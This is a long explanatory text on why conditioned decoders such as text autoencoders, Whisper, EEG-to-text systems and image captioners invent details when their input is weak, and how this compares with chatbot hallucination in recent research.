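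This could mean that the soft tokens lose influence, that the encoder stored the end of the document less accurately, or that early mistakes led to later ones. To tell these apart, researchers would need to give the decoder a correct first half and compare its predictions for the second half with and without the latent.

The decline isn't inevitable. The Qwen version of LLMAE exactly reproduced 97.4% of news articles in the same length range. An early Gemma version did get slightly worse with length, as its BLEU score (overlap with the original) fell from 1.000 for the shortest documents to 0.937 for the longest.

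### When the model has the answer and writes something likelier

A decoder can also neglect information in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues also gave the Llama 3 model that answered "infield" instead of "infidel" rows of identical letters and asked how many letters each contained. It did well when the number was a multiple of ten but got most other lengths wrong every time. Many numbers never appeared among its answers, although the correct answers were spread evenly from 1 to 100.

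On counting, shifted letters and acronyms, the researchers compared the instruction not to rely on prior knowledge with a little further training of either the whole model or one layer. They again tested only on answers absent from that training.

| Task | Original model | Added instruction | Training the whole model | Training the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
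| Shifting letters | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

The instruction more than quadrupled accuracy on counting but barely helped on shifted letters, even though in the "infidel" example the model had just written out the correct letters. A decoder can follow its prior even when the correct information is directly available to it, and telling it to use that information doesn't always work.

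Training also changed the kind of errors the model made. On the counting task, the trained model no longer favored multiples of ten. Its accuracy fell as the rows got longer, as we would expect from a system that counts and sometimes loses track.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the prior inside the model. They first had the model guess an answer without seeing the question, to rank the answers by prior probability. Next they gave it the real question and read off a provisional ranking at each layer. In most layers, the two rankings were related either for nearly all questions or for almost none. The prior seems to enter at particular depths, which may be why training one layer worked so well.

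Two results complicate this explanation. The researchers trained small networks, called probes, to read the correct answer from the model's activations. The probes did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but their accuracy dropped to zero on new answers, so they had apparently memorized the old ones. This means nobody has read the correct answers off the activations, and the claim that the model already had them depends on the results from the instruction and the further training. The researchers also shifted the activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to following the context rather than the prior, but this lowered accuracy to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms.

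### Latents that settle almost every word

The text autoencoders of 2026 show that a fluent decoder can follow its latent very closely. LLMAE appends 256 extra tokens to a text and takes their vectors from a middle layer of the language model as the latent. The later layers then rebuild the text without access to the original. In the Qwen version, each vector has 896 numbers, so even a text of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, gets 224 numbers per token.

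Pathak and colleagues' training method puts little pressure on the encoder to leave information out of the latent. It includes a KL penalty, but the penalty applies to the distribution of each latent dimension across a batch of texts. The batch as a whole can match the reference distribution even when every text has its own distinct latent, so the penalty doesn't discourage storing information the way a VAE's does.

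Other recent systems make similar choices. The text VAE in Cola DLM (Guo and colleagues) keeps the usual KL penalty with an adjustable weight, but doesn't make the latent sequence shorter than the text. It is also trained to fill in masked words, which is meant to stop the encoder from losing the meaning while the decoder memorizes surface wording. In *AURORA-LM*, Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that compression removes distinctions needed to recover the exact words, so they train their autoencoder on reconstruction alone and keep its latent large.

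A large latent also seems to be easier to learn. When Pathak and colleagues trained the Qwen version with 64 latent vectors, it reproduced no document exactly and drifted into unrelated text, with outputs several times too long. They then trained a separate network to compress the latents of the finished 256-vector version into 64 vectors and expand them again. From the expanded latents, the decoder reproduced 34.2% of documents exactly, with word errors of about 1.2%. So 64 vectors could hold nearly all of the text, but direct training had not taught the model to use them.

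To see how much the decoder's output can still vary once the latent is fixed, Pathak and colleagues built an image captioner around the Gemma version of LLMAE. A diffusion model, guided by a photograph's features, turns random noise into a latent step by step. The unchanged LLMAE decoder then turns that latent into a caption. For each of 24 photographs, they decoded one latent five times at temperature 1, and they also drew five separate latents and decoded each once.

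Captions from the same latent differed in 1.6% of their words on average. In one pair of 176-word captions, the only difference was "toward" versus "towards". Captions from different latents for the same photograph differed in about 83% of their words.

We need the second comparison to interpret the first, because a decoder with a very confident prior would also repeat itself, whatever latent it received. Here a new latent changed nearly the whole caption, so the latent determined most of the caption's content.

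The captions still contained invented details. One photograph shows a sign that reads "MAVERICK TENNIS", but the caption gave the text as "Convention Tennis Tennis" and included further lettering that wasn't there. According to a summary of the failures, which a language model wrote from another model's assessments, the captioner also miscounted flocks of birds, gave vehicles the wrong brand names and added turrets to tanks.

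Since repeated decoding changes so little, most of these errors probably arose in the diffusion model. It has to produce a complete latent, including some particular lettering, even if the image features don't determine what a sign says. The decoder then writes out the result, so the latent can support a false claim about the sign that the photograph does not. The diffusion model may also have produced a slightly malformed latent that the decoder turned into the closest English-like text, which might explain fragments such as "TNINS".

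A richer latent leaves the decoder less to invent, but the model that produces the latent has more details to get right. Liang and colleagues write that keeping more information improves reconstruction but gives the upstream model a wider and more complicated range of latents to learn. Pathak and colleagues warn that latents as dense as theirs may need a strong input signal, and a photograph's features may not provide one for small lettering.

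## How does this differ from hallucination in open-ended generation?

A chatbot that answers from memory can also invent specific details and state them fluently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. People usually call this hallucination, and it looks a lot like our decoder's "King Jungjong".

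The standard of correctness is different, though. The birthday is wrong because Kalai was born on another day, whereas "Jungjong" is invented because the latent doesn't indicate him. The name would still be invented if the passage happened to be about him.

The missing information would also have come from a different source. A chatbot can learn a birthday from its training text, so a later version trained on more text might get it right. Our decoder has already learned about Jungjong from its training text, but it lacks a fact about one particular passage, which only the latent could have supplied.

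"I don't know" is a good answer when a chatbot doesn't know someone's birthday. If the decoder gave that answer, it would discard the one thing the latent does carry, which is that the passage concerns Korea. The decoder should instead give a vaguer description, such as "a Korean king". The contrast isn't absolute, since a chatbot with a rough idea of a date can also give just the season.

The last difference is who can check the output. Anyone who can look up Kalai's birthday can check a chatbot's answer about it, but a reader needs the photograph to check a caption. Even the researchers can check a description of an activation only against the source text, which is an imperfect substitute for the vector.

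### Support and truth

A claim can be true or false whether or not the input supports it, which gives four combinations. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) uses the example of a document about an earthquake in 2020. Suppose a program summarizes a news report that dates the earthquake to 2020 and doesn't mention a flood.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
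| **Supported by the report** | "The earthquake struck in 2020", and it did | "The earthquake struck in 2020", but the report has the wrong year |
| **Not supported by the report** | "A flood followed", which did happen | "A flood followed", but there was no flood |

Researchers call the first question faithfulness and the second factuality. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* sorts hallucinations this way, then divides the unfaithful ones into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, and extrinsic ones, which the input neither confirms nor rules out. Dating the earthquake to 2015 would be an intrinsic hallucination, while the flood is an extrinsic one. Both belong in the bottom row of the table, and either can be true. If the report misprinted the year and the earthquake did strike in 2015, the summary would be correct even though it contradicts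 the report.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls a true but unsupported detail a "factual hallucination" and notes that it could improve a summary. A reader who wants to learn about the earthquake may be glad to hear about the flood. But a reader of an activation description wants to know what the activation contains, so a correct name supplied by the prior misleads them as much as a wrong one.

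Papers define hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues call a detail an extrinsic hallucination if it does not come from the source, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" for output that contradicts the training data or the outside world, so the flood that really happened would not be a hallucination by their definition.

A conditioned decoder's claims can be compared with either the source passage or the latent, and the type of error can depend on which is used. Suppose the passage names Jungjong, the latent keeps only "Korean dynastic history", and the decoder writes "Sejong". The error is intrinsic relative to the passage, which it contradicts, but extrinsic relative to the latent, which doesn't specify a king. Many intrinsic errors against the source text therefore don't establish that the decoder misused its latent, since the latent may never have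 held the right answer.

### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two steps, one about training and one about grading.

The first step compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given claim is valid. Any language model can do this task if we count a claim as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test consists half of valid claims and half of random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

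share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the test − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap.

The calibration gap compares how often the model's own output and the training text contain claims above the threshold.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, which is one divided by the number of wrong dates, so the model classifies every date as wrong. It is right about the random errors but wrong about the true date, so it fails half of the test. The formula doubles this one half to get 1, then subtracts 1/364, the ratio of right dates to wrong ones. It also subtracts the calibration gap, which is zero here. The result is a minimum error rate of 99.7%, and a model that picks dates at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

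Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting the facts that appear exactly once. The idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The exact theorem subtracts a few correction terms from this bound. One of them is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and 1.5 with 100 million, so the result is informative only for large training sets.

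A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" every time, but it would be badly calibrated. If a model's probabilities above the threshold are too high or too low overall, rescaling them reduces the log loss, so ordinary training tends to correct them. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Their bound applies to models that stay calibrated, and later training could teach a model to abstain more.

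Later training often fails to remove hallucinations because most benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

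### What carries over to a decoder with a latent

The link between log loss and calibration also applies to text decoders, because they are usually trained with the same loss. The lower bound is harder to apply. It allows for a prompt, so we could treat the latent as the prompt, but it also assumes that each prompt has a fixed set of valid answers and that the training data has no errors. A decoder with an incomplete latent violates one of these two assumptions.

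If we count a king's name as valid when it is true of the passage, "Sejong" is valid for half of the passages with the latent "Korean dynastic history" and an error for the other half, so the latent has no fixed set of valid answers. Kalai and colleagues mention errors that depend on context hidden from the model but don't analyze them. If we instead count a name as valid only when the latent supports it, every name is an error. The training references are full of such names, so the training data is no longer error-free.

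The estimate based on facts that appear once doesn't apply to our decoder either. A chatbot rarely gets a birthday wrong if it appears hundreds of times in its training text. Even if our decoder were trained on the latent "Korean dynastic history" a million times, its sampled names would still be wrong 66% of the time. More data could remove the chatbot's kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, but the decoder's is aleatoric and would remain as long as the latent stayed the same.

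A decoder can make both kinds of error in one sentence. If its latent clearly specifies "Jungjong" and the decoder adds the years of his reign, those years come from what it learned in training, which may be wrong.

The argument about grading applies to any decoder whose scoring gives vague answers little or no credit. It does not cover a decoder trained only to predict references, which can invent details without ever being graded.

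### Questions about things that don't exist

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) looked for signs of guessing inside a language model. They use "confabulation" for made-up answers about entities the model doesn't know, whereas people who write about activations use it for unsupported claims in a description.

The researchers assembled about 1,500 questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and English words. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 described the invented word "plimble" as a rare or obsolete term for making a soft, dull sound, and the invented protein "chlorosylase" as an enzyme that splits chlorophyll. The protein's name probably led to that answer, much as "King" leads our decoder to a plausible king.

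Ardoin and colleagues recorded the model's activation at layer 14, just before it wrote the first word of its answer. They reduced each activation to two numbers and trained a simple classifier to separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. A classifier trained only on celebrities was right 95.8% of the time on the other seven categories. Training on proteins gave 93.9%, airports 74.3%, and medical questions 51.2%, which is about chance.

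This could just mean that the model reacts to unfamiliar names. To check, the researchers trained classifiers on questions that mention the same celebrities but require no knowledge of them. With "What is the last letter of this name?", accuracy on the other categories fell to 50.3%, and with a question about rhyme it fell to 47.8%. The signal therefore seems to depend on whether the question asks for a fact. The separation is imperfect, since a request to write the name backwards still gave 71.2%.

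They then added the direction they had found to the model's activations while it was writing. The unmodified model listed headaches and numbness when asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist. When they pushed the activations one way along the direction, the model replied that there was no such disorder, and when they pushed the other way, it described a different set of symptoms. Moderate pushes reduced confabulation while leaving most answers about real entities intact, but strong ones made the model deny knowledge of real entities too.

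The classifier's labels record whether an entity exists, not what the model wrote about it, and the unmodified model already rejected some of the invented films and books. Ardoin and colleagues also warn that their direction may combine several things, such as an unfamiliar topic and a creative writing style. In Falcon-Mamba, a model with a different architecture, only the direction from the protein questions worked well on other categories, though a classifier using the full activations did better.

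Even so, Llama's activations reflected the lack of information before it began answering, but it often answered anyway. A conditioned decoder might have a similar internal signal for details that its latent doesn't specify. Ardoin and colleagues tested only ordinary questions, so this is a guess.

### Wrong answers from models that have the facts

Many hallucinations occur even though the model has the relevant information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies cases, termed inference misalignment, where the model follows a more familiar association instead. In the paper's example, a model must choose whether Fermi or Einstein is the physicist who contributed to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The words "special relativity" may lead it to choose Einstein, although the description rules him out.

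Their main test has 2,925 questions of this type. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the first condition, the model received only the two names and had to answer from memory. In the second, it also received a profile of each scientist. The researchers also tested the model's knowledge of the deciding facts about the two candidates with two probe questions per item.

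| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
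| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came from models that had answered both probes correctly. Models that got both probes wrong accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

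Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions whose answers can be worked out from the prompt. They illustrate the kind of mistake they had in mind with a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Such mistakes are the open-ended counterpart of unused information, because the model fails to use what the prompt provides. On the 500 questions, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

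Their explanation uses Bayes's rule. Each answer has a prior weight that depends on how often the association behind it occurs in training text, and if the prompt doesn't change the odds, the model gives the answer with the more common association. The explanation depends mostly on the assumption that the deciding fact has no effect, or, in the terms used for decoders, that its information gain is zero. A model that ignores that fact has little but its prior to go on. Hu and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when the two candidates rarely appear together in training text, but they could not check because they had no access to the training data.

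One of the researchers' results rules out the simplest version of the theory, that the model prefers famous names. Claude with low thinking made errors on 17.4% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and on 34.2% of the others. The same pattern held in every setting. The researchers suggest that narrower associations, such as between a person and an award, cause the errors.

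### One phenomenon or two?

We could describe both chatbots and conditioned decoders as sampling under uncertainty, since each has to pick a word even when several remain plausible. We can divide a word's log probability into prior and information gain whether the input is a prompt or a latent. The boundary between the two is also not sharp. Maynez and colleagues observe that a summarizer with a poorly informed decoder behaves more like an open-ended language model, and a summarizer whose input carries no information is an open-ended language model.

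This description fits "Jungjong" and the birthday well, but not errors made with great confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines such errors in the open-weight models Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B. The raw score of the correct answer was on average 9.8 points below that of the chosen token in Mistral and 10.4 points below in Qwen. These gaps make the chosen token roughly 18,000 and 34,000 times as probable, so sampling would almost never produce the right answer. Yet simple classifiers could partly separate true from false using activations from the middle layers, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study selected confident errors, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

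Confident errors are hard to explain as sampling under uncertainty, but they don't distinguish chatbots from decoders. Llama 3 wrote "infield" for "infidel" even though the correct letters were in its context, and a decoder can similarly ignore its latent. Either kind of model can also lack the information it needs.

The better argument for treating them separately is that they need different remedies. If a chatbot is missing a birthday, developers can add more training text or put the birthday in the prompt. More training text can't supply the king missing from the decoder's input, so a remedy has to change the latent, add another input or make the description vaguer. A chatbot that improves with scale is therefore weak evidence that a larger decoder will invent less.

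Checking also differs, because no document lists what an activation contains. Hu and colleagues tried several error detectors on the scientist questions, using answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Detectors based on uncertainty, such as those that look for disagreement among repeated answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on the same scale. A checker that received both scientists' profiles scored 0.987. It had far more information, so the comparison isn't fair to the other methods, but it suggests how much a written reference helps.

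On balance, one theory can explain how both chatbots and decoders come to write unsupported words. We still need a separate account for each of where the information went missing and what would count as a correct answer.

### Summaries and answers from retrieved documents

Some systems belong partly to both groups. In retrieval-based answering, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as its training memory. The profiles in Hu and colleagues' test are an ideal case, because they always contained the right information. Real searches can return the wrong document or none, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when that happens.

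The right standard depends on what the user wants. If the model correctly recalls an answer that the documents don't contain, that is fine for a user who only wants the fact. But it is a problem for a lawyer who needs a source for every statement, particularly if the answer appears beside a citation that doesn't support it.

A summarizer receives the article as input, but it can still add details it learned in training. Restricting it to names from the article only partly solves this. When the method in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* replaced an invented name with the wrong name from the article, it turned an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one.

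Conditioned systems can also invent details more often than their training examples do, whereas a model that imitated those examples perfectly would invent them at the same rate. According to *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), Dziri and colleagues found this higher rate in conversational models of the GPT-2 generation. Greedy decoding, which made the decoder name every king Sejong, could account for some of the difference.

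Data extraction is closer to our Korean example. Researchers who review medical evidence use language models to pull facts such as participant numbers from published studies. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review whose latest edition covers work up to 2024, describes models given extra training on reports of randomized trials. When these models were given other kinds of studies, they filled in information expected in a randomized trial. Other models, without such training, made up participant numbers.

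## What do speech, image, translation and brain-signal decoders write when the input is weak?

Speech recognizers sometimes write whole sentences for recordings in which nobody speaks. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that any text counts as invented in these cases, because the correct transcript is empty, so researchers can test for invention by counting the recordings that produce text.

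### Speech from silence and noise

Much of this research concerns Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 interview recordings, averaging about ten seconds, through Whisper in the spring of 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. Whisper usually transcribed the speech well, but for 1.4% of the recordings it added phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one recording, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" and continued, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When the researchers ran the same recording again, the transcript continued with a step about egg wash instead.

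The first sentence of this transcript roughly matches the audio, but the second is based only on the first, since a text that begins with buttering bread is likely to continue as a recipe. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence or made-up health problems.

The true rate was probably higher than 1.4%. The researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed, so they missed any text that Whisper invented identically both times.

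Pauses seem to contribute to Whisper's invented text. Whisper added text to 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Voice-detection software found no voice in an average of 41% of each recording of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others. Within each group, though, pauses took up only slightly more of the recordings with invented text than of the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia), so pauses alone don't predict the errors very well.

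In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 affected recordings. Services from five other companies invented nothing comparable on these recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison favored the other companies because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four other recognizers on recordings of noise, and they wrote text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own system, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5%.

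### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran the speech recognizer Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings of street noise, animals, machines, silence and other sounds without speech. The model wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Rarer transcripts included "subtitles by the amara org community" and "hello everyone welcome to my channel".

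The researchers trace these phrases to transcripts of online videos in Whisper's training data. A subtitle credit is a particularly bad reference transcript because nobody says it aloud. If a training example pairs the silent end of a video with a credit, the decoder learns to write words where there is no speech. The biographies that named a band missing from the table caused the same kind of problem.

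This makes it harder to say that "thanks for watching" comes from the prior alone. If silence often accompanied the phrase in training, silence raises the phrase's probability, so the phrase has a positive information gain. The decoder would be responding to its latent, but in a way it learned from faulty references.

One experiment hints that silence itself makes Whisper more likely to write stock phrases such as "thanks for watching". Barański and colleagues took 80 speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added either silence or other non-speech sounds. With silence, 67.5% of the errors they detected contained phrases from their list of common inventions. With other sounds, only 21.6% did, and most errors were repetitions of earlier text. A direct test would have to compare the probability of "thanks for watching" given silence with its probability when the decoder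 has no information about the audio.

The particular sound usually has little influence on the words Whisper writes. The researchers cut or repeated 200 sounds to different lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. When it wrote text, that text matched its output for the original recording at most 31% of the time. Animal sounds are a partial exception because they often produced words such as "woof", which the latent supports in a sense, although a dog's bark isn't speech.

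A more thorough search for a probable transcript made the problem worse. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. When the researchers increased the number of candidates from one to five, the rate of detected errors in speech with added sounds rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. The share of those errors that contained common invented phrases also rose, from 25% to 53%. If the decoder gives a stock phrase a high probability, a more thorough search is more likely to find it.

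### Where the error arises inside a speech recognizer

A recording of an air conditioner contains no words, so its latent can't specify any. But the latent often encodes that no one is speaking.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier could detect signs of hallucination in the activations of Whisper's encoder. The researchers also changed those activations while the model was running. Their best method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features. It reduced the rate of invented transcripts on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% in Whisper large-v3 and from 72.6% to 14.1% in a smaller version, with little loss of accuracy on real speech.

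*AED Hallucinations*, a post on a personal blog, describes a classifier trained on one speech model's decoder activations to tell invented transcripts from genuine ones. On new recordings, the classifier flagged 458 of 463 invented transcripts and passed 793 of 799 genuine ones. The author listened to the 11 apparent mistakes and blamed 10 on wrong labels in the dataset. Much of the signal separating the two kinds of transcript was present before the decoder wrote its first word, and came from the decoder's first read of the encoder's vectors. Pushing the encoder's activations further in the direction of "no speech" removed about half of the invented transcripts.

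These results suggest that models can contain information about their input that they don't use when writing text. A simple classifier can tell speech from non-speech using the latent, but the decoder writes text even when there is no speech. In experiments by Ardoin and colleagues, Llama's activations also distinguished questions about real celebrities from questions about invented ones, yet the model often answered both. We can't tell whether the same thing happened with the interview recordings from 2023, because nobody examined the activations behind the bread recipe.

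In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Whisper's decoder that cause it to invent text. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 clips of city sounds, each up to four seconds long. It wrote text for 99.97% of them, though for more than half of the clips the text was just "so". Conformer-CTC, a recognizer with a different design, wrote text for 13.5%. It labels short stretches of audio, can label them as blank, and does not use its earlier words as input. The comparison fits the idea that Whisper invents text because its decoder tends to continue what it has already written, but the two models also had different training.

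Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, components that mix in information from the tokens already written. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer reduced the rate of invented transcripts to 24.1%, but raised the share of wrong words on clear speech from 2.1% to 3.6%. Retraining only those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts worked better. It reduced the rate of invented transcripts to 15.5%, and the share of wrong words on clear speech was 2.2%.

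Retraining the entire decoder in the same way almost eliminated invented transcripts, but the error rate on real speech rose to 100%. This may have happened because a decoder retrained only on empty transcripts stops writing. The three heads don't act independently, since turning off heads 1 and 11 together worked less well than turning off head 1 alone.

These studies give three rates for Whisper large-v3 (40.3%, 86.9% and 99.97%), and none of them is a general error rate. The researchers used different recordings and did not all count the same outputs. For example, Barański and colleagues ignored transcripts with only punctuation, while Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues counted any output. The city-sound clips were also short, and very short clips cause many errors.

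### Sentences from brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It doesn't require surgery, so a program that could turn EEG into text would help people who can't speak. But the signal is noisy, and for several years published systems appeared to work much better than they did.

Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested EEG-to-text models against a noise baseline. They used ZuCo, a collection of EEG recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. For each word, the models received numbers summarizing the reader's EEG signal while the reader looked at it. The researchers trained one version of each model on these numbers and another on random noise, then tested both versions on both kinds of input.

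They also compared results when the decoder receives the correct earlier words, as in teacher forcing, with results when it has to continue from its own words. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for a system built on BART, a pretrained language model. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Training input | Test input | Correct earlier words supplied | Decoder's own earlier words |
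|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The brain-signal decoder scored just as well without brain recordings as with them. Giving it the correct earlier words as it predicted each new one almost tripled its score, which made a decoder that gained nothing from the recordings look moderately successful.

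One of the test sentences comes from a film review and begins "It's not a particularly good film". Someone who has the words "It's not a particularly" can often guess "good" without seeing a brain recording. If the decoder guesses wrong, the test replaces its guess with the correct word before the next step, so the decoder always predicts from the correct preceding words and its mistakes never accumulate. A language prior can predict many words from that context alone, so the score can look the same even if the EEG adds no information. The decoder wouldn't have this help when someone used it to communicate, because the program wouldn't know the intended sentence.

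When the EEG decoder had to predict each word from its own earlier output, it turned the same film review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." A model trained and tested on noise wrote that "he" had attended the University of Virginia and taken a degree in political science. Many outputs began with "He was", a common sentence opening in Wikipedia biographies. When given the correct earlier words, the EEG and noise models produced identical scrambled text for this review.

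The noise baseline shows that these decoders got almost nothing from the EEG, but not whether the recordings lacked the information or the decoders failed to use it. T5, another language model tested, scored 16.6 with EEG and 15.5 with noise when it used its own words. The difference might reflect a little real information from the EEG, but it is too small to tell.

### Can better brain decoders escape the prior?

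Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison with eight models. On ZuCo, real EEG again did no better than noise. They blame the data, because a person's EEG for the same sentence varies from day to day, and ZuCo has no repeated readings from which a model could learn what stays the same.

The researchers therefore recorded EEG from two people over eight days as they read Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them. Each sentence came up 4 times in one set and 16 times in another. The models turned the EEG into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents meaning, instead of text. The score was the correlation between this embedding and that of the correct sentence. The best model scored 17.1% with real EEG and 6.5% with noise. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, its score fell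 to 7.0%.

Each of the eight models has the same noise score on the new recordings as on ZuCo, to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be chance, so the researchers may have reused the old noise baseline. The fall from 17.1% to 7.0% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that baseline.

A score of 17.1% is still far from readable sentences. The models trained on other repetitions of the test sentences, and adding sentences from outside the test set didn't improve the results, so the models may be recognizing familiar sentences rather than working out new ones. In a direct comparison of the recordings, two from the same person on different days were only slightly more similar for the same sentence than for different ones (18.3% against 17.7% on one measure). For recordings from different people, that measure was slightly lower for the same sentence than for different ones. EEG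 may carry some information about a sentence, but probably so little that the latent is missing most of the words.

*Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the decoder depend more on the EEG signal. An earlier system, GLIM, no longer received the correct words during testing but still wrote fluent sentences in the same few patterns when its input was pure noise. The new system, SemKey, first estimates four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, its sentiment, its length and how predictable its wording is. It adds these properties to the decoder's prompt, and the decoder also attends to the EEG vectors as it writes each word.

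When SemKey receives noise, it produces a disordered string of tokens, so a reader can see that something is wrong. This shows that the output depends on the input, but not that the words SemKey writes for real EEG are correct. Its topic label has only two values, biography and film review. A decoder that gets this label right won't turn a film review into a biography, but it could still invent everything about the film.

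*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) decodes only a short, ordered set of "semantic anchors" from the EEG, and a language model then builds a full sentence from them. The paper concludes from control comparisons that the improvement comes from the brain signal rather than from the language model alone. Even so, the anchors may carry real information while the language model supplies the words that connect them.

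A decoder's wrong sentences can be as specific as its right ones. *NeuSpeech* (2024) decodes recordings of brain activity into Dutch. One of its outputs reproduces, word for word, a sentence about strange-tasting fruity drinks at a party. Another describes a skinny drunk who avoids a bouncer because he has something to hide, but the correct sentence is about a company's tenth anniversary. The second output is so odd that the decoder probably didn't assemble it from a faint signal. It may have learned the whole sentence in training and selected it for the wrong recording.

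### Objects that aren't in the picture

Image captioners usually have a much richer input, so their inventions tend to be smaller. A common invention is an object that isn't in the image but often appears in similar scenes.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) proposed a way to trace these errors by comparing a caption with the predictions of two other models. An image model predicted objects from the picture alone, and a language model predicted the next word from the preceding words in the caption. In one example, the caption mentioned a fork that wasn't in the picture. The image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", so the error matched the language model's predictions much better.

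The researchers define language consistency as 1 divided by the word's rank in the language model's predictions. "Fork" ranks first, so it scores 1, while a word ranked tenth would score 0.1. Image consistency is the probability that the image model assigns to the word.

High language consistency shows that the prior could have produced the fork by itself, but not what the captioner's latent contained. The encoder might have lost information about the small objects on the table. It might have kept weak evidence against a fork, which the prior outweighed. Or it might have clearly recorded a table without a fork, and the decoder didn't use that information. The image model's output suggests that the photograph gives little reason to mention a fork, but the captioner's latent may have kept less detail than the photograph.

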